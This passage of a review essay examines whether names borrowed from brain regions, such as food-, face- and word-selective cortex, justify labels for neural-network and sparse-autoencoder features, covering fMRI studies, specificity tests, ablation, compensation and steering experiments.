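Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022), in *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, gave an algorithm each voxel's response to each photograph, without information about what the photographs showed or where the voxels were. The algorithm expressed the responses as a sum of about twenty components per person, much as an SAE does with a layer's activity. Five components were consistent across people, and the photographs that activated them most showed scenes, faces, food, writing and bodies. The team first found this in four participants, then publicly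 registered their predictions and confirmed them in the other four. The result also strengthens the case for the four older names, because the researchers did not choose the categories in advance, as they would when comparing faces with houses.

Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023, *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*) labelled 1,000 photographs by hand and looked for voxels that responded more to food than to everything else. They found two strips, one on each side of the FFA. They then ran a new experiment with greyscale pictures of food on scrambled backgrounds and found food-selective regions next to the FFA in every participant.

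Pennock, Racey and colleagues, in *Color-biased regions in the ventral visual pathway are food-selective*, first looked for voxels that were more active when a photograph's colours were more saturated. These also formed two streams beside the FFA. The photographs that activated the streams most showed bananas, doughnuts and pizzas, along with round objects and warm colours. Of the six properties of the photographs that the team compared, the amount of food best predicted activity in both streams, in both hemispheres and in all eight people.

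The three groups that reached this conclusion studied the same eight brains, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would normally be. Independent support comes from a new experiment by Jain and colleagues and from a second dataset in which Khosla and colleagues found the food component again. Khosla and colleagues also repeated the analysis with equal numbers of pictures from nine categories, including clocks, giraffes and aeroplanes, to check that the component was not simply a result of how many food pictures people had seen. Only faces and food produced highly selective components.

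Their explanation for the earlier failures is a problem for SAE-BrainMap. Neurons that respond to food seem to share voxels with neurons that do other things. The food component's response had an average correlation of 0.53 with how prominent food was in a picture, but the correlation was only 0.41 in the voxels that contributed most to the component. For faces, the voxels were as selective as the component. A feature that matches a "food" voxel may therefore be matching the voxel's response to something other than food. The same mistake is less likely with a "face" voxel.

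### Colour, setting or grasp?

Food and colour are correlated in photographs, but food explains more of the brain response. Khosla and colleagues found that food in cool colours activated their component more than other objects in warm colours. The component's correlation with food was still 0.58 after they removed the influence of colour, curvature and texture, while its correlation with colour was only 0.16 after they removed the influence of food. Pennock and colleagues also found a large effect of food and a smaller, separate effect of colour. A feature for saturated colours would therefore still partly match the food regions, and in SAE-BrainMap it could easily look like a weak food feature.

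Colour can mark out brain regions that have little to do with colour. In *The colors of images preferred by individual voxels*, Pennock, Racey and colleagues (2026) averaged the photographs for each voxel, giving more weight to those that activated it more. The colours of these averages changed at many known boundaries between regions, because colour varies along with other things in natural scenes.

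A more serious problem is that the component's preference for food may depend on the surrounding context. Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024) reached this conclusion in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex* after testing the component in six new people. It again responded more to food in everyday photographs, and turning the photographs grey made little difference. The preference was smaller for close-up views of surfaces such as tabletops, and they found no preference when they cut out the food and other objects and placed them on a white background. The study is a conference abstract with a small sample, but two of its three authors had discovered the component, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

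Jain and colleagues' greyscale pictures also had no natural setting, yet they activated food regions. The reason for the difference is unclear. One possible explanation is that food regions contain neurons with different preferences. Bao and Gong (2025), in *Food-Specific Areas in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex*, recorded single neurons in a food-selective region of macaques and found that some preferred food in realistic photographs and others preferred cut-out food. An fMRI voxel mixes the two kinds, so its response to a cut-out sandwich could depend on their proportions. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers propose framework to identify food selectivity origins in the brain* reports stronger evidence that setting matters. Food in context drew additional responses, perhaps because it reminds people of eating.

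Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex*, tested whether the response reflects what people do with food. People pick up a slice of pizza and move it towards their face, as they do with a toothbrush. The team scanned 20 people while they looked at greyscale pictures of tools, animals, other objects and foods that Americans usually eat with their hands. They mapped the voxels that responded more to food than to animals and those that responded more to tools than to animals. The overlap, measured as the share of all mapped voxels that were on both maps, averaged 43% in an area on the side of the brain, 36% on the underside and 20% in a strip of the parietal lobe, which helps to guide movement.

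Animals are a weak comparison because food and tools might overlap simply by both being inanimate. This is a real worry for the area on the underside of the brain, which vehicles and furniture also activated more than animals did. On average, their activation covered 73% of the overlap between food and tools. Vehicles and furniture did not activate the other two areas, so the case for grasping is stronger there. Even so, the overlap between food and tools was low among the voxels that responded most strongly, and Ritchie and colleagues do not think the visual cortex represents food and tools as the same thing.

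The two food regions differ, so there may be no single answer. Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues (2025), in *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex*, found that the outer region partly overlaps with regions for tools and other objects that people handle. The inner region lies between the face and scene regions, and its responses depended partly on how cluttered the picture was and, to a lesser extent, on colour. They also confirmed an earlier finding that responses to hands and tools overlap, but found no significant overlap between hands and food. Features that matched either region would get the label "food", though a match to the outer region might have more to do with handling objects and a match to the inner region more to do with cluttered pictures.

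More detailed labels are even riskier. Marrazzo, Pimpini and colleagues (2026), in *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex*, say the basis of food selectivity is still debated. They showed 25 women 96 pictures of food and found that patterns of brain activity partly reflected how many calories people thought each food had. But this would not justify calling any of these responses a calorie signal, because people's ratings of calories and healthiness were so closely related that the effect of calories was no longer reliable once the researchers controlled for healthiness.

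### Removing the concept from the picture

The best way to separate food from plates, colours and tables is to change the food and leave the rest of the picture alone. Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, automated this kind of test. Their system, BrainTRACE, works through a list of 260 visual concepts, such as surfing, clocks and handwritten text. For each concept:

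1. An image generator makes pictures that show the concept, and the system finds more in existing collections.
2. A language model suggests ten related concepts that might cause confusion, such as a beach or a man fishing in the case of surfing, and the generator makes pictures of those.
3. An editing model changes some of the original pictures to remove or replace only the concept. A sign with writing on it becomes the same sign with painted shapes.
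4. Another model checks that the concept is absent from the comparison pictures.
5. An encoding model predicts how each voxel would respond to all of these pictures.

BrainTRACE then calculates a specificity score for each voxel:

specificity = ½ [(P − N) + (P − E)]

P is the voxel's average response to pictures of the concept. N is its average response to the ten related pictures that activate it most. E is found by taking the voxel's highest response to any edited version of each picture, then averaging across pictures. Suppose a voxel has a predicted response of 1.8 to a picture of a surfer. Removing the surfer lowers the response to 0.7, but replacing the surfboard with a kayak raises it to 1.9. E uses only the higher value, so this picture contributes 1.8 − 1.9 = −0.1, and the voxel looks more like a detector of people on water than of surfing.

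Golbari and colleagues first applied the specificity score to an older method, which selects the voxels that respond most strongly to pictures of a concept. In one participant, 73.4% of the resulting regions had a negative score, including the one for surfing, which earlier researchers had presented as a discovery. When BrainTRACE selected voxels by specificity instead, it reported no region for some concepts. Failures on new pictures fell to 23%, and 38.7% passed. If these are shares of all 260 concepts, more than a third of the regions it reported still failed.

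Golbari and colleagues conclude that most of the regions the older method finds respond to factors correlated with the concepts, not to the concepts themselves. The test is too strict to show this in every case, because it compares the average response to the concept with the highest responses to related pictures. If a voxel's responses to 100 related pictures follow a bell curve, the ten highest will average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. A voxel whose average response to the concept is 1.5 standard deviations above that mean would fail this half of the test, despite a clear preference for the concept. Some comparison pictures also still contained the concept, especially when it was a broad one such as sky or reflection. The 73.4% figure therefore supports the claim that strong activation alone doesn't justify a name more than it supports the claim that three in four names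 are wrong.

The classic regions did well on the same test. For concepts related to bodies and to words, 99% of the 100 most specific voxels lay inside the region named for that concept. The figure was 90% for faces and 74% for places. The figure for places may be lower partly because scenes are harder to edit out of a photograph than faces. The researchers give no figure for food, but they list it among the concepts the test supported.

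The main limitation is that most of the responses are predictions. Nobody in the scanner saw the edited pictures, so the method's key comparison depends entirely on the encoding model. That model learned from ordinary photographs, in which food usually appears with plates and tables. If it relies on the plates, it will predict a strong response to an empty plate even if the real voxel would hardly respond. Khosla and colleagues used an encoding model to predict responses to look-alike pairs, such as a banana and a yellow crescent moon, and it predicted a stronger response to the food. Fang and colleagues measured real responses to cut-out objects and did not find this preference. The two studies used different pictures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but the difference is a good reason to check predictions in a scanner.

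Golbari and colleagues used measured responses where the dataset had suitable photographs. In tests of specificity against related concepts, 47 of 260 were statistically significant on measured responses, compared with 173 on predicted responses and about 13 expected by chance. Many concepts are rare in the dataset, so the lower number does not mean that the other claims of specificity are false. BrainTRACE suggests pictures for follow-up scans.

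When the feature belongs to a network, the same test doesn't need predicted responses, because the feature's activation can be measured directly. Mao and colleagues could take the photographs that most activate their food feature, replace the food with crumpled paper of the same colour, and check whether the feature stays active.

### How much each name can support

The last column of this table describes the brain regions. The evidence for their roles in reading and in how faces look comes from patients, so a feature that only matches a region's responses would need its own evidence that it plays the same role.

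| Region | Agreed | Disputed | Strongest label that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Responds most to faces; stimulation on the right can distort them | Whether expertise, shape or social behaviour explains the preference | "Responds most to faces and affects how they look" |
| Bodies | Responds most to bodies and body parts | How far nearby responses to hands and tools reflect a shared role in action | "Responds most to bodies" |
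| Words | Responds most to writing in people who can read; damage nearby can impair reading | What it contributes to naming and spoken language | "Responds most to written words and contributes to reading" |
| Scenes | Responds most to views of places | Whether it represents layout, context or routes for movement | "Responds most to scenes" |
| Food | Responds more to everyday photographs with food in them, even in greyscale | Whether the cause is food itself, its setting or the way people handle it | "Responds to food in everyday photographs" |

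## Whether similar responses show the same function

Suppose a feature responds like the brain's word region, and that region contributes to reading. To conclude that the feature also contributes to reading, we have to assume that things that respond alike have the same function. This bridge premise is not always true. Defenders of borrowed labels can rely on the weaker claim that it usually holds for brains and for networks trained on similar problems, but the evidence for that is mixed.

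### Predicting binary digits from decimal ones

A simulation from the brain-imaging literature shows how the inference can fail. It uses the numbers from 0 to 99,999 as stimuli. Each number's 17 binary digits stand in for the responses of 17 voxels, and its five decimal digits for the features of an encoding model. A linear regression was trained on 90% of the numbers to predict the binary digits from the decimal digits, then tested on the other 10,000. On average, the correct number's binary pattern ranked above 70% of the test patterns in similarity to the prediction, compared with 50% by chance. By the reasoning common in brain imaging, this result would mean that the 17 simulated voxels represent decimal digits, even though they represent binary digits.

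The regression works because the two codes are systematically related. The first of the 17 binary digits is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards, so it is always 0 when the first decimal digit is 0 to 5, always 1 when that digit is 7 to 9, and could be either when that digit is 6. Across all the numbers, these two digits have a correlation of 0.82, higher than the best match in SAE-BrainMap. If someone had assigned the binary patterns to numbers at random, the regression would have learned nothing that carried over to new numbers.

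Replacing each decimal digit with a letter changes only the symbols, and the same procedure then predicts perfectly. Because the simulation has no noise, a score of 70% means that the binary and decimal codes differ. In a brain scan, noise could explain the same score.

How a system represents something is different from the causal role of that representation. He and colleagues point out that a cash register could add in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, so different codes can serve the same function. Things that always change together can also have different functions. In an electronic cash register, the display and the memory both hold the running total, but only the memory feeds the next addition, so the register still adds correctly if the display breaks.

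### The same category, different responses

In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) examined how closely neural networks resemble brains. They showed 35 trained networks the pictures from a standard fMRI localizer and looked for units that responded significantly more to one category than to each of the others. Every trained network had units selective for faces, bodies and scenes. None of 20 untrained networks met the same standard.

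They then took 515 photographs that all eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset had seen three times. For each photograph, they averaged the response over a network's selective units and over the voxels of the corresponding brain region, and correlated the two averages across photographs. They also compared patterns, by measuring how differently the units or voxels responded to each pair of photographs. In a conference abstract, Dipani and Ratan Murty give these median correlations over nine brain regions:

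| | Between people | Between networks and people |
|---|---|---|
| Average response | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Pattern of responses | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Noise in the scans makes the gap between 0.56 and 0.71 look smaller than it is. When the full paper corrects for this noise, the correlations between people for the face, body and scene regions rise to about 1. Even the best network fell short of this by 0.25 to 0.32 for the average response and by 0.43 to 0.75 for the pattern. The networks' face-selective units were also typically less similar to the fusiform face area (FFA) than some other human regions were, including one that responds most strongly to bodies. Such a loose resemblance is a poor reason to name a unit after one region instead of another.

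The researchers also tried a method similar to SAE-BrainMap's. They picked the best-matching unit for each voxel using 485 photographs, then tested the chosen units on the other 515. The median gap for the average response was still 0.22 to 0.26. But they averaged the matched units before comparing them with the brain, and they used a network's ordinary units rather than SAE features, so the result doesn't rule out a close match for a particular feature.

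To find out where the responses differed, they looked for odd cases in one person and one network, and tested their ideas on the other seven people, new photographs and ten networks. Some ideas failed this test. Three differences held up:

- **Faces:** the FFA responds similarly to human and animal faces, while face-selective units in networks respond much more to human ones.
- **Bodies:** the units are highly sensitive to whether limbs are visible, but the brain's body region is only weakly sensitive to clothing.
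- **Scenes:** people in a scene strongly reduce the response of the brain's scene region and have less effect on the units.

A localizer would miss all of these because it compares only broad categories. Suppose half of the variation in responses comes from differences between categories and half from differences within them. If a unit's responses match a region's perfectly between categories but are uncorrelated with them within categories, the correlation will be close to 1 across category averages but only 0.5 across individual photographs. This may help explain why AlKhamissi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 with the FFA across ten categories.

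Strictly speaking, these mismatches count against the match premise. But a localizer establishes only a weak match, so borrowing a label on that basis requires a stronger bridge premise. Someone who names a unit after the FFA this way has to assume that the two have the same function because they respond most strongly to the same category, even though they respond differently to dogs.

### Selective units that seem not to matter

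Even a closer match would not show whether the network uses the feature. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers inferring mechanisms should distinguish the information a system represents from the information it uses. They cite a study of human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

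*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) summarises an earlier dispute about image classifiers. Ari Morcos and colleagues silenced units and found that a unit's selectivity for a class did not predict how much it contributed to the network's performance. Bolei Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy class by class and found that a few units mattered a great deal for particular classes. Both findings can be right, because a selective unit can look unimportant when researchers measure only overall accuracy. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, losing a unit that is essential to just one of them lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

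Dipani and Ratan Murty removed the selective units from encoding models that predict brain responses, and the predictions hardly changed. Hu and colleagues, who include Ratan Murty, cite this work alongside Morcos's paper as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to importance for a task. That overstates what the work shows, because Dipani and Ratan Murty did not remove the units from the networks and measure how well the networks then did their own task.

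Other experiments did intervene on the network. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports one in which researchers removed the pattern of activity in a vision transformer that correlated most with a given class, and repeated this for ten classes. In the deeper half of the network, this hurt performance on other classes more than on the class itself, which is the opposite of what naming the pattern after its class would suggest.

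*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests whether the statistical association between a language model's feature and an answer predicts the effect of removing that feature. Gemma 2 completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature most strongly associated with the answer barely changed this probability, while removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. Guo, Li and Chen picked this example after seeing the results, but they also ran a broader comparison on four pairings of a model with a sparse autoencoder. Predictions based on association got the direction of a removal's effect right in only 17% to 35% of cases. Predictions based on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in activity, were right in 91% to 97%. The low scores don't mean that association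 points the wrong way, because the association method predicts no change for any feature that is inactive at the end of the prompt, and such predictions presumably count as misses.

The same paper proves a more general result. Write h for a layer's activity and F(h) for the network's output. Suppose that across all the inputs studied, the activity never varies along some direction, and let ζ be a vector in that direction. Now imagine a second network whose output is

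F′(h) = F(h) + ζ · (h − h₁)

where h₁ is the activity on one of the inputs. The added term is zero for every input studied, so the two networks have identical activity and identical outputs. If a researcher pushes the activity by a vector u, however, the effects in the two networks differ by u · ζ. When u has any component along the unexplored direction, a longer or reversed ζ can make this difference as large as one likes, in either direction. Two systems can therefore respond identically to every test input and still react differently to an intervention. The result has less force when the inputs are varied enough for the activity to move in every direction. In the paper's own evaluation, each group had at most eleven prompts, so nearly all of a typical push lay outside the range that the prompts covered.

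A feature may also have no single role to name. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compares how removing the same feature from Gemma 2 changes the output in many contexts. Few features had one consistent effect. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features that help to copy or look up something earlier in the prompt. This makes sense because the output of copying depends on what the model is copying.

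### Compensation after removal

When researchers switch off a component to find out what it does, which is called ablation, the result also depends on how the rest of the system reacts. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, whose singing suffers at once when researchers suddenly silence a certain brain region but recovers when they destroy that region permanently. The sudden silencing disrupts other circuits that receive the region's signals, which makes the region look more essential than it is. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish causal relevance (changing a component affects behaviour) from causal role (the operation the component performs).

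In language models, ablation more often makes a component look less important than it is. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), removing a single SAE feature rarely changed behaviour already known to depend on it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar result for a unit that distinguishes grammatical words such as "the" from words with more content. Removing it had a negligible effect on the model's predictions, which the researchers attribute to other units carrying the same information. They recommend removing the shared direction from all these units at once.

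Other components may also seem to take over after a removal, which researchers call self-repair. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this impression is misleading. They studied how four language models judge whether a statement is true, and found one or two neurons in each that accounted for more than half of the verdict. They then weakened the signal in these neurons step by step and measured how much each of 81 other components contributed to the correct verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a straight line:

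E(λ) = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is gone, and −1 when the researchers have replaced it with the signal for the opposite answer. The term "own" is what the component contributes at λ = 0. If γ is negative, as it was for 52 components, the component is a counterweight, which offsets part of the signal even in the intact model.

In an invented example, a neuron adds 10 to the score of the correct answer, and a counterweight adds 1 − 4λ, where λ is 1 when the neuron's signal is present and 0 when it is removed. The total is 10 − 3 = 7 in the intact model and 0 + 1 = 1 without the signal, so removing the neuron's contribution of 10 lowers the score by only 6. The counterweight follows the same rule throughout, although its change from −3 to 1 makes it seem to have switched from opposing the answer to supporting it.

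Ahmad and colleagues present this as a single explanation for self-repair, although an earlier study concluded there was probably no single mechanism. Their evidence comes mainly from one kind of task, and they chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words for "true" and "false", so the explanation may not cover every case. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) supports part of it in a vision model, where compensation depended on what the removed block had computed and not just on the size of the disturbance.

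Removing several parts together can reveal a role that single removals hide. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant region in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover in time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models by removing a known set of components and searching for others that become important as a result.

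Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, could suppress any one of three features in the language model Qwen3 without harming unrelated tasks such as writing a recipe. When they suppressed all three, a strict detector found placeholders instead of real content in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the model equally strongly. So finding no effect from removing one feature is only weak evidence against its label.

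### Evidence for convergence

The best argument for the bridge premise is that similar problems may have led to similar solutions in brains and networks. Dipani and Ratan Murty's comparison of trained and untrained networks fits this idea, since the category-selective units appeared reliably only after training. Prince and colleagues found that training without category labels was enough to produce them. Silencing units selective for different categories impaired recognition in different ways. The units also predicted responses in the corresponding brain regions when the researchers tightly restricted how the units could be combined.

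In one case, a borrowed label predicted the effect of an intervention very well. AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the most face-selective 10% of units in the vision part of their model, Topo-Omni. The model's ability to identify faces fell almost to zero, while its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects changed little. Suppressing the units for those other categories left face identification almost intact. When they instead pushed 15% of the face units towards a "face" response, the model reported faces in nearly every picture. Similarly, when doctors stimulated the face region of one patient, the patient saw parts of faces on a box.

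Three things limit this result. The task was to sort pictures into categories, so the result supports "detects faces" but not "recognises people". Topo-Omni was also trained to keep units with similar responses close together, which may have given its face units a more distinct role than they would have in an ordinary network. The intervention also involved many units at once, so it can't justify a name for any single unit.

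Experiments in other kinds of network also suggest that a unit's responses are some guide to its importance. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports that switching off 26 neurons linked to classical music and jazz affected an audio model's classifications more than switching off random neurons. It also improved accuracy for country and pop, which one would not have predicted from the label. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons (about 7%) in Pythia-160M, a small language model, had counterparts in GPT-2, which was trained separately. Removing these neurons harmed Pythia-160M's predictions much more than removing the same number of other neurons from the same layers. Neurons that recur across models therefore seem unusually important, though this doesn't show that each one does the same thing in both.

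Networks may also converge on larger structures when they don't converge on single features. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across training runs and model sizes. They cite work in which the overall method a network used stayed fairly constant while the components that carried it out changed. They also advise researchers to treat the choice of what to explain, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis.

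### Three tests for one feature

Suppose feature 2291 belongs to a network that answers questions about photographs. Its responses match those of the brain's word region, so a researcher labels it "written words" and suspects it helps the network read. Two other plausible labels are "signs and packaging" and "fine strokes". All the results below are invented.

The first test uses new pictures on which the three labels make different predictions:

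| Pictures | "Written words" | "Signs and packaging" | "Fine strokes" | Share on which 2291 is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words drawn in sand with a heel | Active | Inactive | Inactive | 88% |
| Blank road signs | Inactive | Active | Inactive | 6% |
| Bare twigs against the sky | Inactive | Inactive | Active | 9% |

The results clearly favour "written words". *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) applies the same approach to faces by testing vision models on objects that only look like faces. The researcher should also search a large collection for the pictures that activate the feature most, since these may suggest a rival explanation that nobody had considered. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) ran such a search using predicted brain responses in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*.

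Pictures of sand differ from pictures of road signs in many ways besides writing. For the second test, the researcher takes 200 photographs of shop signs and replaces the letters with painted shapes of the same size and colour, much as BrainTRACE does for brain regions. The feature's average activity falls from 4.0 to 0.5. As a control, the researcher removes an equally large object from each photograph, such as a bin or a bicycle, and the activity falls only to 3.9. Nearly all of the response depends on the writing. If the activity had fallen only to 3.0 without the letters, three-quarters of the response would have come from something else.

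So far, the results show only what the feature responds to. In the third test, the researcher predicts the effect of an intervention before carrying it out. If feature 2291 helps the network read, switching it off should lower accuracy on questions about the text on signs by at least 20 percentage points and change accuracy at counting people by no more than 2. Reading accuracy falls only from 80% to 79%, so the prediction fails.

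Before giving up the label, the researcher checks whether other features compensate when feature 2291 is off. Four others also pass the first two tests. Switching off those four leaves reading accuracy at 55%, and switching off 2291 as well lowers it to 35%. Counting is unaffected. Switching off five random features that disturb the layer's activity equally leaves reading accuracy at 78%. So 2291 contributes to reading, but the effect shows only when the other four are off. "One of five features that support reading" is a fair description, while "the reading feature" would suggest that the network cannot read without it.

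The researcher can also steer the feature by adding its direction to the network's activity on pictures of blank signs. If the label is right, the network should start to report writing that isn't there. Testing several strengths is important because the effect can vary. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a feature whose most activating text suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model gave disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strong amplification removed the disclaimers, and at a moderate strength some answers sounded like a contemplative philosopher instead. The sign of the steering also matters. An early version of the steering test in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) pushed one direction the wrong way and measured an effect of exactly zero.

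If feature 2291 passes all these tests, the researcher no longer needs the brain to justify its label. The brain match suggested the hypothesis, and experiments on the network confirmed it. The tests can also help evaluate the bridge premise for untested features. If a researcher tested 100 brain-matched features drawn at random and found that 60 had the role their label implied, a similar feature from the same network would have about a 60% chance of having the role its label implies. Instead of assuming the bridge premise, the researcher could then use evidence to estimate how often it holds.

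### How the doubts add up

Because the argument for a borrowed label needs all three premises, its conclusion can be doubtful even when each premise is fairly likely. Suppose the match premise has a probability of 0.8. If it is true, the label premise has a probability of 0.7, and if both are true, the bridge premise holds for this feature with a probability of 0.6. The probability that all three are true is

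0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336

or about 0.34. These figures are only illustrative, but none of them is especially pessimistic. Stronger evidence for the match would not help much. Raising the first figure to 0.95 lifts the product only to about 0.40, whereas raising the bridge premise to 0.9 lifts it to about 0.50.

The probability that the label is right may be higher than 0.34, because the label can be right even if the argument for it is wrong. For example, a feature might help the network read even though its match with the word region was due to chance. If the label would still be right in a quarter of the cases where some premise fails, its probability is 0.336 + 0.664 × 0.25, or about 0.50. The argument guarantees only the 0.336, and the rest has to come from other evidence, such as the pictures that activate the feature or an ablation.

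A more modest label, such as "responds most to written words", avoids much of the doubt. It doesn't describe a causal role, so the bridge premise has a probability of 1. Hardly anyone would then dispute the label premise, which might have a probability of 0.95. If the probability of the match is still 0.8, the argument supports the label with a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.76.

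## When the reference was itself labelled by models

The estimates above assume that people learned what a brain region does without using the model whose features they want to name. This is true of the FFA, which neuroscientists named long before today's networks existed. But AI models now write many descriptions of brain regions and proteins, and a name borrowed from such a description may have come from a model.

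Circular labelling happens when researchers use a model's features to describe a brain region, then use that description to name features of the same model or a similar one. Suppose an image model has a single feature for surfers and beaches because they usually appear together in its training pictures. Researchers use the model to predict a brain region's responses, find that the predicted response is strongest for pictures of surfers on beaches, and label the region "surfing". Someone else then notices that the feature matches the region and names the feature "surfing". The match seems to confirm the name, though the region may respond only to beaches.

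The brain recordings still matter because they determine which of the model's features best predict the region. But errors in the region's description are no longer independent of errors in the model. If the model can't distinguish two things, the description will probably confuse them too, so comparing the model with the description cannot reveal the mistake. Mao and colleagues came close to this problem when they treated an encoding model's weights as the ground truth about voxels. A similar problem arises when one language model names both the region and the feature, because the agreement may reflect only how that model tends to label things.

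The loop is harmless if researchers treat the model's description as a hypothesis and test it on measured responses to new pictures. It also does little damage when people can easily check the model's work, such as marking which photographs contain a dog. A useful control is to repeat the procedure with the brain recordings paired with the wrong pictures. If it still produces the same label, the recordings contributed nothing to that label.

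### Word axes from brain recordings

The brain-based axes that Andric proposed came from recordings of 12 people listening to 60 stories, made with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Andric built and used the axes as follows:

1. For each two-second stretch of a recording, measure how closely the signals at different sensors stay in step, and compress the result to 128 numbers.
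2. Train a regression to predict these numbers from how common each word is, its part of speech, and how much a GPT model's representation of the text changes.
3. Average the predicted numbers for each word, then average across people. This gives an atlas of words.
4. Separate the atlas into 20 axes with a statistical method for unmixing signals.
5. Train a second regression to predict a word's position on each axis from a language model's activity. Its weights give a direction for steering the model.

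Andric averaged predictions instead of the recordings because the recordings are noisy. But each prediction is a weighted sum of the regression's inputs, so the recordings affect the atlas only through the weights. An atlas built from word frequency could easily contain a frequency axis regardless of how the brain responds to frequency.

To test this, Andric rebuilt the atlas without each input and checked how well the new axes correlated with the originals:

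| Input removed | Axes compared | Correlation with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | Frequency axis | 0.19 |
| Part of speech | Axes linked to part of speech | Below 0.3 |
| Change in the GPT representation | Four main axes | 0.82 to 0.95 |

Andric therefore calls the frequency axis supervised, meaning its label was among the inputs. The last row is good evidence that the four axes were not copied from GPT. When Andric replaced the GPT input with word2vec, an older and simpler way of representing words, the correlations were still 0.64 to 0.93.

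However, without the GPT input, only word frequency and part of speech are left, so the surviving axes can be rebuilt quite closely from the weights and two properties of words that can be measured without a brain scan. One of the four axes separates animate from inanimate words, and this difference remained after Andric controlled for frequency, word length and how unexpected each word was. Andric did not control for part of speech, which could explain some of the difference, since personal names and most pronouns refer to people.

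The steering results don't depend on the atlas in the same way, because word frequency can be counted directly in the text. Adding the brain-derived frequency direction to a middle layer of TinyLlama, a small language model, shifted the frequency of the words it wrote by 0.92 standard deviations, while a random direction had almost no effect. A direction computed directly from common and rare words shifted it by 1.67. In GPT-2, the brain-derived frequency direction had no effect. The direction separating function words, such as "the", from content words had an effect in all three models tested.

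Andric argues that the brain data add something. A direction trained only on text shifted word frequency the wrong way and made the writing less fluent, while the brain-derived direction made it more fluent. The two directions therefore differ, but this does not show that the recordings caused the difference. Repeating the procedure with shuffled recordings would help test whether they did. For now, "frequency direction" is a well-supported name in TinyLlama, but "brain-grounded" is much less certain.

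### What a disagreement would have counted as

*BrainExplore* (Wasserman, Cosarinsky and colleagues, 2025) automated the description of brain activity. The researchers used SAEs and other methods to split each visual region's responses into recurring patterns. A model that handles both pictures and text captioned the photographs that activated each pattern most, and a language model suggested what the captions had in common. This produced a list of about 1,300 concepts, which the captioning model then checked against the photographs.

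Each person had seen only about 10,000 photographs in the scanner, so the researchers added some 120,000 more with responses predicted by an encoding model. The average number of concepts that fitted at least one pattern rose from 104 to 219 for the SAE and from 11 to 207 for another method. Some of this gain probably comes from having more data. But the predicted responses contain only what the encoding model's image features can express, which may make them easier for another image model to describe.

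Wasserman and colleagues also scored their descriptions on measured responses held back from the labelling, which is a safeguard. However, the final score averages the results for measured and predicted responses, so a pattern could score 0.2 on measured responses and 0.9 on predicted ones and still pass the threshold of 0.5.

They then validated the method by checking its results against what neuroscientists already believed. The FFA's average response matched people and faces, and the place regions matched locations. A language model also judged which concepts fitted each region's known role. This check could have failed, since the researchers would have had good reason to distrust the method if the FFA had matched kitchens. But they treat concepts that fit a region's known role as support for the method, and unexpected concepts as signs that much about the cortex remains unknown, so hardly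 any single pattern could count against the method.

They report surfing as one of the patterns for the brain's body region. The surfing voxels that failed Golbari and colleagues' test were selected by a different method, so their failure doesn't refute this pattern. But a similar problem here would not have been revealed by checking that the pattern agrees with the region's general role.

*BrainExplore* also used a more demanding test, which checked whether different people's brains gave the same concepts. The share of concepts found in all eight people was higher than chance in six of nine regions, but not in the visual word form area. But the same encoding model predicted everyone's responses, which may have made the eight people look more alike than they are.

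Researchers can also validate an encoding model against scans it has not seen. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) introduced TRIBE v2 in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. The model predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text from the features of existing AI models. They ran standard localizers on TRIBE v2 and compared the predicted maps with maps measured in people from a separate dataset. The maps were significantly correlated, and the predictions included the regions for faces, places, bodies and written characters. A mismatch would have counted against the model.

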